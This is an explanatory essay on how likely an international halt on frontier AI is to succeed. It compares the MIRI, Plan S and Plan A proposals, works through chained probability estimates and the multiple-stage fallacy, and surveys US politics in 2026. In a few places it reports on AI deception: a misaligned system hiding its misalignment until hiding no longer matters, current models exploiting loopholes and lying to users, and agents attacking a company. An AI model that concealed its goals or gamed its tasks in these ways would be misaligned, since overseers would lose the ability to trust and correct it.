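# The probability that an international AI halt succeeds, step by step

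## What an international AI halt is and what it means for one to succeed

An international AI halt is an agreement among states to stop advances in general AI capability, for a fixed period or until stated safety conditions hold. Most versions would let people keep using existing AI systems but stop work on more capable ones, above all work that leads towards superintelligence. No such agreement exists, though several groups have drafted or sketched one. People who agree that the world badly needs a halt still disagree widely about its chances.

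Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions differ slightly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define it as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts and plans. He told Lawfare in August 2026 that a superintelligence must be better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper. Nobody has built AI that meets either definition, though several companies say publicly that they are trying.

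Developers train modern AI systems with an automated process that adjusts billions or trillions of numerical weights until the model performs well. No programmer writes the model's behaviour by hand. Training requires computing power (compute), measured in chips or in total arithmetic operations (FLOP). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods, lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed has historically fallen about threefold each year, so a limit on compute alone gets weaker with time.

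Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals that people intend for it, including in situations that nobody could test beforehand. Alignment pessimists think that AI built on the present course will probably escape human control, with catastrophic results. Their case starts with the limits of training. Scher and colleagues argue that developers cannot directly set a model's goals in its weights, and cannot be certain how it will act in circumstances unlike those of its training. Current models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts. People can survive and correct failures of that size. But in Rodriguez's interview with him, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo worries that a sufficiently capable misaligned system might recognise that it is misaligned and hide this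 until hiding it no longer mattered. Developers would then get no warning from ordinary trial and error. He thinks a few months are probably not enough to solve this problem, and he does not expect people to solve it in time on the current trajectory.

The argument for a treaty is that one careful actor cannot gain much time by slowing down alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, they estimated that the next closest actor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These are rough figures for reaching the current frontier, and they say it is unclear how much longer it would take to get from there to ASI.

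A government could seek a halt without accepting that loss of control is likely. Scher and colleagues rest much of their case on a 10% chance of extinction, which they regard as unacceptable by the standards that governments apply to nuclear power. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that surpasses humans at 10% or more. They add that a halt would help against mass unemployment, misuse and geopolitical instability.

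### Three proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers are among the most pessimistic in the field, published the most fully drafted proposal in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the compute used in any new training run, restrict research that leads towards ASI, and monitor AI chips to check that members comply. The proposed cap, 10²⁴ FLOP, is well below the present frontier. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 counts about 30 models trained with more than ten times as much by 2025, starting with GPT-4. Existing models would stay in use. The agreement has no end date, but Scher and colleagues suggest that states might lift it once alignment research has been solving its problems for years, experts agree that the methods work on ASI, and strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project are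 in place. That could take decades. They concede that the agreement would mean giving up real benefits of AI and the American lead, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

Plan S is the AI Futures Project's name for stopping AI capability work outright. It is best read as a family of proposals, which could include MIRI's agreement. In the group's 2026 scenario, Plan S is one of the options before a US president. Kokotajlo says he wrote it up in less detail than the main plan and left its ending open. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the scenario, he calls it a serious proposal that might be better than the plan his group recommends. One reader suggested destroying chip factories and the machines that equip them, so that a race could not restart for 10 to 20 years even if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo counted this as a variant of Plan S but was unsure whether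 it was better than his own plan, because a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter far more if everyone else had given theirs up.

The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A in *AI 2040*, which states plainly that the plan is not a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the plan opens with countries declaring their computing infrastructure and the whole world temporarily pausing new training runs during negotiations. Training then resumes under rules that require companies to publish their research methods. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, describes the later stages in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same pace, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level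 of the best human experts and set very large numbers of those AIs to work on alignment. Superintelligence follows around 2040 in the story, but the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

Plan A contains two halts with years of permitted progress between them. Semafor reported it as a temporary pause of frontier research, and Axios' *First look* (2026) as a proposal to slow everything down. These descriptions are incompatible, but each fits part of the plan. MIRI's agreement and Plan S, by contrast, are meant to stop progress in general capability from the start and keep it stopped, so an estimate of the chances of one of these proposals is not an estimate for the others.

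### What counts as success

Suppose someone puts the chance of a successful halt at 10%. The figure could refer to at least four events.

The least demanding definition is that states sign a treaty. Signing guarantees little. Alexander gives the example of the nuclear deal with Iran, which by his count barely lasted two years. A stricter definition is that the treaty holds for ten years. This suits Plan A, which aims to take about a decade. It suits MIRI's agreement much less well, because ten years might be only a third of the time needed. A treaty can also stay formally in force while one party secretly breaks it.

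A third reading is that nobody builds ASI before people know how to build it safely. This is the stated purpose of a halt and probably what most pessimists have in mind. But someone still has to judge when people know enough. Governments could keep an agreement for twenty years, conclude that researchers have solved alignment, lift the restrictions and turn out to be wrong. The halt would then have failed on this reading, even though its formal conditions for ending had been met.

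The broadest definition of success is that the world averts catastrophe, whether or not a halt is the cause. If alignment proves easier than pessimists expect, this could happen without a treaty, so the chance of averting catastrophe may be much higher than the chance that a halt succeeds. The halt's contribution is the difference between the risk with it and the risk without it. But the broad definition is harder to meet in one respect, because it covers dangers besides loss of control. Kokotajlo listed loss of control first when he spoke to Lawfare, followed by concentration of power and a third world war. An ASI that faithfully obeyed a handful of people would be safe in the narrow sense but might still lead to a permanent dictatorship.

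Published estimates for these events differ widely. In Rodriguez's interview, the authors give a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it happens, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. That implies about an 85% chance of avoiding total catastrophe if the plan is adopted, and about a 4–17% chance that it is adopted and total catastrophe is avoided. A headline could call 5–20%, 85% or 4–17% "the odds that Plan A succeeds".

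### The five steps

For a halt to work in the sense that pessimists care about, where nobody builds ASI before it is safe and the halt is the reason, five things have to go right. Each one is a question:

1. **Decision:** does a leading government decide to seek a halt?
2. **Agreement:** do the United States and China agree to one, and do the other countries that matter join?
3. **Enforcement:** do the parties detect violations and stop them?
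4. **Duration:** does the agreement last as long as it needs to?
5. **Sufficient use of the time:** do people use the time gained well enough to make ASI safe?

The probability that all five go right, the total, is then

P(total) = P(decision) × P(agreement | decision) × P(enforcement | both) × P(duration | all before) × P(time suffices | all before)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The formula is an identity of probability theory. It holds for any five events, however strongly they depend on one another, so nobody who uses it has to assume that the steps are independent.

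The conditions strongly affect these probabilities, though, and are easy to forget. P(agreement | decision) is the chance that Washington and Beijing would agree to a halt in a world where a leading government is already alarmed enough to ask for one, rather than as things stand in October 2026. Whatever alarmed that government, such as a disaster or a narrow escape, has quite likely alarmed the other one too. This political will also carries over into enforcement and duration, so someone who judges each step by today's conditions will get a product that is too low, which is one of several known faults of multiplied estimates.

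The boundaries between the steps are partly arbitrary. Decision and agreement overlap on the gradual path in MIRI's *Summary*, where the two governments first promise jointly not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They then set up direct channels between officials and give advance notice of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits on training. On this path, they bargain for years before either decides on a halt. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States would do better to regulate at home first and approach China afterwards, which would spread the decision step over a long series of domestic laws.

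Enforcement and duration overlap even more. If inspectors find a secret data centre in the sixth year, the offending state refuses to close it, and the other side gives notice and withdraws, one analyst will call this a failure of enforcement and another will say that the agreement did not last. Either label is fine as long as the collapse is counted under only one factor. Counting it under both makes the overall estimate too low, and omitting it from each on the assumption that the other covers it makes the estimate too high.

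The line between duration and sufficient time causes a different difficulty, because how long the agreement has to last depends on how hard the safety problem is. Let T be the number of years for which an agreement works and N the number of years that people need to make ASI safe. Success requires that T be at least as large as N. Neither number is known in advance, so it is tempting to fix a round figure and multiply the chance that the agreement lasts ten years by the chance that ten years are enough if it does:

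P(T ≥ 10) × P(N ≤ 10 | T ≥ 10) ≤ P(T ≥ N)

The left side is never larger than the right, because it leaves out some successes. For example, researchers might finish in year four and the agreement collapse in year six, or the work might take twenty-five years and the agreement last thirty. An estimate that uses a fixed number of years is therefore a lower bound on the probability of these last two steps together, and it could be much too low for anyone who is very unsure about T and N.

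Plan A also fits the five steps imperfectly. It lets capability rise to the level of top experts, which adds a way to fail, since AIs that developers trained entirely within the rules could escape control. A strict halt mostly avoids this risk. An analyst applying the five steps to Plan A would most naturally count the risk under the use of the time, but that factor would then measure something different from the same factor for MIRI's agreement.

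Nobody has observed any of the five steps for AI, so every probability given for a step is either a personal judgement or the output of a model that takes such judgements as inputs. Older treaties offer comparisons, and MIRI borrowed many of its draft articles from nuclear and chemical arms control, but how well those comparisons apply to AI is also a matter of judgement. Kokotajlo thinks AI differs from nuclear weapons in an important way. A state's own warheads are very unlikely to go off by accident, but he considers it more likely than not, under current conditions, that its own AIs would turn on it. If governments came to believe that, each would have a reason to stop that didn't depend on its rival, and the record of nuclear diplomacy might make agreement look harder than it is.

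## How step-by-step probabilities are multiplied, and how the method goes wrong

The formula that multiplies the five steps is an instance of the chain rule of probability. For two events A and B, the conditional probability P(B | A) is by definition P(A and B) divided by P(A), so

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

We can add a third event by treating "A and B" as one event and applying the definition again, and we can repeat this for any number of events.

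An example with invented numbers shows why the conditions matter. Of 1,000 equally likely futures, a leading government seeks a halt in 300. The United States and China agree to a halt in 120 of those 300. They also reach an agreement in 5 of the other 700, where a smaller promise grows into a halt that nobody set out to get. The chain rule correctly gives the probability that a government seeks a halt and the two countries agree as 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, or 12%. The overall probability of an agreement is 125 in 1,000, and using that instead of 0.4 gives 0.3 × 0.125, which is less than 4% and under a third of the right answer.

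Conditioning on the success of earlier steps usually raises the probabilities of later steps in a halt, but it can also lower them. For example, the two governments might agree quickly because the treaty has weak inspections and asks little of either side, which would make enforcement less likely to work.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making an event look improbable by listing many stages and giving each too low a conditional probability. His main example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver, who edited the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, listed six stages Trump would have to pass: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire contests, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame.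 He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1 in 64, and Silver put the total at 2%.

Trump won the nomination, but events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, so his win alone doesn't show that 2% was unreasonable in August 2015. Yudkowsky's complaint is about the last two of Silver's six factors. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's original 50% for each remaining stage implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%, which requires about 87% at each stage. The fifth and sixth factors were supposed to assume that Trump had already won primaries and outlasted most of his rivals, and 50% looks far too low in that situation.

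Silver had already raised his estimate on his own. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports that he gave Trump 12 or 13% in early January. Nobody had voted yet and Trump still had at least four stages to pass, so a 50% chance at each would have given him 6% at most. In his post-mortem, Silver mainly blamed the error on how he and his colleagues had turned their "subjective odds" into percentages without a formal model. They hadn't built one because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972 and offers little data.

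Yudkowsky names three faults in the method. Jeff Kaufman quotes them in full in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), because Yudkowsky's other example was one of Kaufman's own posts. In that post, Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him, meaning that he would be frozen at death and one day revived, by multiplying the chances of avoiding each of a long list of possible failures. Yudkowsky called this an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy.

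The most serious fault is to use unconditional probabilities for later stages. Kaufman replies that he didn't do this. He had stated in a footnote to his post that each guess assumed nothing earlier on the list had gone wrong. For example, his figure for the organisation going out of business covered only futures in which society hadn't collapsed. But he concedes that even someone who knows to use conditional probabilities finds it hard to update far enough on a success they are only imagining.

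A subtler problem, and probably the main one, is that a forecaster's guesses about different steps tend to come from the same few habits of thought. Someone who believes that governments never act until it is too late will use that belief for the decision, the agreement and the enforcement alike. In a future where a government has acted in time, the belief has already been wrong once, but it is easy to apply it unchanged to the next step. People also tend to make such estimates because somebody else disagrees with them. If the optimist turns out to be right about the first two steps, the pessimist has some reason to trust the optimist on the third, even if the steps seem unrelated and the pessimist doesn't understand why the optimist was right.

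How far to update is an open question, and a forecaster can go too far. Setting every later factor near 1, on the grounds that everyone will take the danger seriously by then, is the opposite mistake to Silver's. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) considers whether alarming behaviour by weaker AI systems would lead people to deal with the danger in time, and finds the history of climate change sobering. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments took notice at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem has kept getting worse. An alarmed government could likewise fail at the later steps.

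Another fault Yudkowsky identifies is people's reluctance to assign high probabilities. If each of ten steps really has a 95% chance, the total is 60%. Someone who thinks it immodest to go above 80%, and gives each step that number, will get 11%. A motivated sceptic can lower the answer further by splitting the steps. Splitting doesn't change the total if the probabilities rise to compensate, so that a step with a 50% chance becomes two with about 71% each, but people who dislike high numbers won't raise them enough. Kaufman admits that his first attempt had a similar problem, with so many entries for unspecified "other" failures that together they came to 75%. He says that he fixed this in a later version and that Yudkowsky still considered it a trick. He also denies being a motivated sceptic, saying that he wanted cryonics to work and had chosen the probability at which he would sign up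 before he built the model.

Forecasters who know about the fallacy don't necessarily avoid it. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) discuss Silver's coin-flips and warn against using unconditional probabilities in place of conditional ones. They also remark that small answers are "nearly guaranteed" once someone accepts a product of many uncertain factors. At least one critic accused them of the error anyway. The critic reasoned that even a skilled forecaster has perhaps a 90% chance of not setting the first factor too low, 80% for the second, and so on down to 50% for the sixth, which leaves an 8% chance of underestimating none of them. But the critic also multiplied six invented numbers to reach a small one, and didn't consider that a factor set too high could make up for one set too low.

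The remaining fault is leaving out alternative routes, which treats an optional stage as necessary. Kaufman saw only one serious path to revival and put the main alternative at under 0.1%. For a halt, how much this matters depends on the definition of success. If the halt itself must prevent unsafe ASI, most of the five steps are hard to skip. If averting catastrophe by any means counts, the product leaves out every future in which alignment turns out to be easy. A fixed ten-year deadline for the last two steps also leaves out successes.

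Yudkowsky advises against using the method at all. Kaufman thinks it is generally good because it makes people think through the steps and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting plans to go better than they do. He points out that people routinely use it for conversion funnels, where they estimate what share of potential customers gets through each stage on the way to a purchase, and in his experience this works much better than guessing the overall rate. The comparison is limited because a business can count how many people pass each stage, which nobody can do for halts. But refusing to multiply doesn't remove the difficulty, because the chain rule is true even if Silver misused it, and a person who estimates the total directly is still implicitly taking a view of every step.

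### The mirror error

People can also make an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen. Suppose an advocate of a halt lists ten developments that might each prompt a government to act, such as a disaster, a whistleblower or a mass movement, and gives each a modest 10% chance. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 65%. If the true figure for each is 3%, the chance of at least one is only 26%, and it is lower still if the developments tend to occur together. People seldom do this calculation openly. More often they say only that there are many ways for something to happen and leave the listener to infer a high probability.

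The same kind of argument can be made against a halt. If a halt can fail in ten independent ways, each with a 20% chance, it has an 11% chance of success. This is the same as the earlier ten-step calculation, because avoiding each failure is a step that has to go right. An argument that lists dangers instead of steps can therefore still commit the multiple-stage fallacy.

### What experiments on judging chains found

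Psychologists studying how people judge conjunctions (events that require several things to happen) have mostly found a bias in the opposite direction. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between gambles on a single event and gambles on a series of such events. Their choices suggested that they overestimated the chance of everything in a series happening and underestimated the chance of at least one thing happening. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe an experiment with three bets:

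- drawing a red marble from a bag that is half red, which has a 50% chance;
- drawing red seven times running from a bag that is 90% red, replacing the marble each time, which has a 48% chance;
- drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, which has a 52% chance.

Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven, choosing the less likely event each time. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to anchoring, in which people start from the chance of red on each draw in the series, 90% or 10%, and don't adjust far enough. Because a plan usually succeeds only if every step does, they expect planners to be too optimistic. For the same reason, they expect people to underestimate the chance that a complex system such as a nuclear reactor breaks down.

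Later work found that the size of the error depends on the task. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, had students learn the contents of several boxes of marbles by sampling, then asked them for the chance of drawing particular colours from two boxes at once. Students who had to work from memory overestimated these chances by 20 percentage points on average, and students who could see their own earlier estimates for each box overestimated by 8. Many seemed to take something like a weighted average of the two probabilities instead of multiplying them. The paper's model gives the smaller probability a weight of 0.8, so chances of 50% and 80% combine to 56%, although the correct answer is 40%. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, had already concluded that people use different strategies in different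 situations.

These findings are compatible with Yudkowsky's, because most of them concern people who judge the whole chain by feel. Someone who writes down five numbers and multiplies them with a calculator can't make the averaging mistake, but the numbers themselves can still be wrong, and on this point the same experiments give Yudkowsky some support. In the first experiment by Nilsson and colleagues, students estimated, on average, an 83% chance of drawing a solid-coloured marble from a box in which 95% of the marbles were solid. Over five independent steps, that error would lower the total from 77% to 39%.

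But the pull towards the middle also raises estimates of low probabilities. In the second experiment, students working from memory estimated a 25% chance as 34%. Five steps at 34% give a total more than four times as high as five at 25%. So reluctance to use extreme numbers lowers the total only when the true factors are high. Someone who thinks the steps of a halt are unlikely to succeed can't assume that their own estimate is too low for this reason. The experiments also barely test the most serious fault, because one box of marbles gave no information about the next and the students had no earlier success to update on.

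A diplomat who judges a finished draft treaty as a whole will probably be too optimistic about whether it will work if each part looks sound. An analyst who lists the steps and multiplies their probabilities is more likely to be too pessimistic, especially if the list is long and one underlying cause affects most of the steps. A single estimate can contain both errors, because each of the five steps is itself a chain. For enforcement to work, inspectors have to notice a secret data centre, governments have to believe them, and somebody has to be willing and able to shut it down. A forecaster who assigns enforcement a single probability may set it too high by judging this inner chain by feel, or too low by forgetting that the earlier steps must already have succeeded and what that implies about the world. Nobody can say in general which error is larger.

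### A common cause

An example shows how ignoring a shared cause distorts the result. Suppose that political will, the willingness of those in power to accept the downsides of a halt, is either high or low throughout. It is high with probability 0.2, and then each of the five steps succeeds with probability 0.8. If it is low, each succeeds with probability 0.1. Given the level of political will, the steps are independent.

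Taken alone, each step has probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. An analyst who multiplies these gets 0.24⁵, or about 0.0008. The correct method is to multiply within each case and then weight the two results:

P(total) = 0.2 × 0.8⁵ + 0.8 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.066

The true total is about 80 times higher. The chain rule gives the same answer if the analyst conditions properly, because every success is evidence that political will is high:

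| Step | Chance that will is high, given earlier successes | Chance of this step, given earlier successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.80 |

Most of the updating happens after the first two steps. By the third, the analyst should be considering almost only worlds with high political will, where a factor of 0.24 would be badly wrong.

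Nearly all of the total comes from the case where political will is high. Doubling the chance of high political will, from 0.2 to 0.4, doubles the total, while raising the chance of each step under low will from 0.1 to 0.2 barely changes it. On these numbers, a halt attempted with low political will almost never works, so people who disagree about the total should mostly argue about how likely high political will is and how well a halt would go with it.

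The factor of 80 depends on the numbers chosen, and a weaker common cause gives a much smaller correction. If each step has probability 0.4 when political will is high and 0.2 when it is low, the overall probability of each step is still 0.24, but the total probability that all five succeed is only 0.0023, about three times the naive product. When five steps each have probability 0.24, the total can be anywhere from zero, if they never all succeed together, to 0.24, if they always succeed or fail together. Calculating the total therefore requires judging how the steps depend on one another as well as how likely each one is. Real political will can also fade between the signing of a treaty and its tenth year, which would weaken the link between early and late steps compared with the example.

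### Ranges instead of single guesses

A single guess for each factor can hide how little evidence supports it, while a range at least shows how unsure the forecaster is. When Silver suggested after the fact that he should have started Trump's chances at 10–12%, Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, objected that such a figure "creates the appearance of rigor, but not the substance". Wang, who ran a rival forecast based on polls, suspected that Silver's new number was high enough to reduce embarrassment and low enough to stay credible.

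Using a range for each factor instead of a single estimate can also change the answer. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives a toy example about why people have seen no signs of alien civilisations. The chance that intelligent life arises at a given star is the product of nine unknown factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 with intelligent life on average, and the chance of it having none would be around 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Drawing each factor at random from its range, and repeating this many times, leaves 21% of the simulated galaxies with no intelligent life. The average is still 100 stars per galaxy, but all the stars in a galaxy share the same nine factors, so a few low values can leave the whole galaxy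 without intelligent life.

A halt differs in that, for the purposes of one estimate, it happens once or not at all. Its probability is the average of the product over everything the forecaster is unsure about. If the uncertainties are independent, this average equals the product of the midpoints, so using ranges instead of single values doesn't change the total. If each of the five conditional probabilities could lie anywhere from 20% to 80%, multiplying the midpoints gives 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, and so does the full calculation with independent ranges. The full calculation also gives the spread, with the product falling between roughly 0.5% and 9% about nine times in ten. Multiplying the five lowest values and then the five highest would give a range of 0.03% to 33%, which exaggerates the uncertainty because five independent factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme.

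The five factors may well not be independent, though. If the forecaster is unsure about something that affects them all, such as how frightened governments will be, they will all be high together or low together. In the extreme case where they always take the same value, the average product rises from 3.1% to 7.3%, even though the range for each factor is unchanged. This is the common-cause effect again, but with a continuous range of political will instead of two levels. To allow for it, a forecaster can draw a value for each factor so that related factors rise and fall together, multiply the values, repeat this thousands of times and average the results.

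Putting ranges on the probabilities in the formula doesn't account for the possibility that the formula itself is wrong, for instance because it omits a route to success. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated risk is conditional on the argument behind it being sound. In the paper's example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and a reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand when the argument is flawed, the reader's overall estimate should be about one in a million, a thousand times the report's.

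The same correction greatly changes very small estimates of a halt's chances but barely changes moderate ones. Suppose a forecaster allows a 10% chance that the five-step model is badly wrong, and would put the chance of success at 5% if it is. A calculated total of 0.08% then rises about sevenfold, to about 0.6%, while one of 6.6% falls to 6.4%.

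## Whether a leading government decides to seek a halt

The first step succeeds if the US or Chinese government makes a halt its policy and seeks the other's agreement. An American law directing the government to negotiate a ban on superintelligence would count, but a hotline for reporting AI incidents or safety rules that let every company keep training more capable models would not. By the end of November 2026, neither government had publicly taken this step.

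A government has to decide early enough to negotiate a halt and set up inspections before anyone builds a system that people can't control. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments didn't act decisively. If negotiating and setting up inspections took two years, a government would have to decide by 2028, when Donald Trump will still be president. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2038 can allow for two more presidential elections before the decision.

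### Support for pacing and support for a halt

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of progress. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories did not call for a stop or pause.

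The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count showing that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed. Senior people signed at a much higher rate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told reporters he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow down.

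In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must actually slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in July. His plan has three parts:

- outside evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's;
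- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He thinks even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support.

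None of this is support for a halt. Amodei, the best-known advocate of slowing down, publicly rejects what MIRI wants governments to do. He wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great and that safe AI is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was not possible.

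How much the calls for pacing should raise an estimate therefore depends on the proposal being estimated. Plan A lets capability rise at a rate that governments control, and Amodei's global step is a weak version of the same idea. MIRI's agreement or Plan S would require the industry's leaders to change their minds or a government to overrule them. Kokotajlo did raise his odds of a good outcome after the letter, and Mowshowitz also became more hopeful. Mowshowitz attributes such changes partly to the letter's likely influence and partly to the discovery that so many people would sign it.

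Pacing could still lead to a halt. Governments would need many of the same tools for both, such as ways to check what other countries are training. Some signatories want those tools for more than a slowdown. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban in the near future, and should prepare for either. But another signatory at OpenAI said he was against stopping and would fight a permanent pause.

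Pacing could also take the place of a halt. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the letter plays down the danger. Experts disagree, he says, over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed about it that way. He especially objects to the letter's talk of security measures and oversight. He expects these to be useless against AI that is rapidly improving itself, and thinks they make the problem look manageable by normal means. If he is right, alarmed politicians could adopt some audits, feel that they have acted and lose interest. Mowshowitz accepts that the wording is vague but defends it as necessary to get so many signatures. Both could be right, since wording that attracts signatories who oppose a halt is also weaker evidence of support for one.

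### Congress and public opinion

A halt has some support, including in Congress. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gathered more than 50,000 signatures for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forced to dissolve. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the bill would also direct the United States to pursue international agreements against superintelligence. Passing it would therefore complete the first step, a leading government deciding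 to seek a halt, almost by definition.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence is unlikely to pass soon. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes its chances as poor in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. The same report names employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill, so some people at these companies support a ban, but nobody has shown that this support is nearly as widespread as support for pacing AI development.

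Bipartisan bills would require less than a halt. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) describes two. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models, and the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses a catastrophic risk. A company could comply with both and keep working towards superintelligence.

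Public opinion is well ahead of Congress, though how far depends on the question. Three polls from September 2026 asked quite different things.

In an AP-NORC Center poll, 64% of adults said AI is developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", as did 54% of Republicans (Pointer, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, 2026). The question doesn't measure support for a halt, because someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting it to stop.

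In a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, Americans wanted to slow AI development, but very few wanted to stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*.

Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal, and 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, while 25% opposed it. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, the question combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so the result doesn't show how many people would support the ban alone. It also doesn't necessarily contradict the CBS poll, because a person might want ordinary AI to keep improving and still oppose building superintelligence.

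These numbers suggest that a president who sought a halt would start with a receptive public. They are much weaker evidence on whether voters would push a reluctant president to seek one. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither, so neither party yet gains much from the issue. That may change before the 2028 election, since several possible candidates published AI plans in September.

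### The president's position and the cost of stopping

Trump has opposed even the milder proposals. Within days of Amodei's essay, he said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He called the dire warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them (NPR, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). Later that month he told the UN General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. On 19 November, at a summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said people must manage its bad elements very carefully (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*).

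Donald Trump declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" in a November post quoted in RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). He uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the post doesn't show that he wants AI far beyond human ability.

Trump's main argument against slowing down is about the race with China. In principle, it applies only if the United States slows down alone, since a halt that bound China equally would not give China the lead. But Trump has also rejected international regulation, which rules out the kind of agreement that would answer his objection. To seek a halt, he would have to reverse both positions or come to see a deal with Beijing as something other than regulation.

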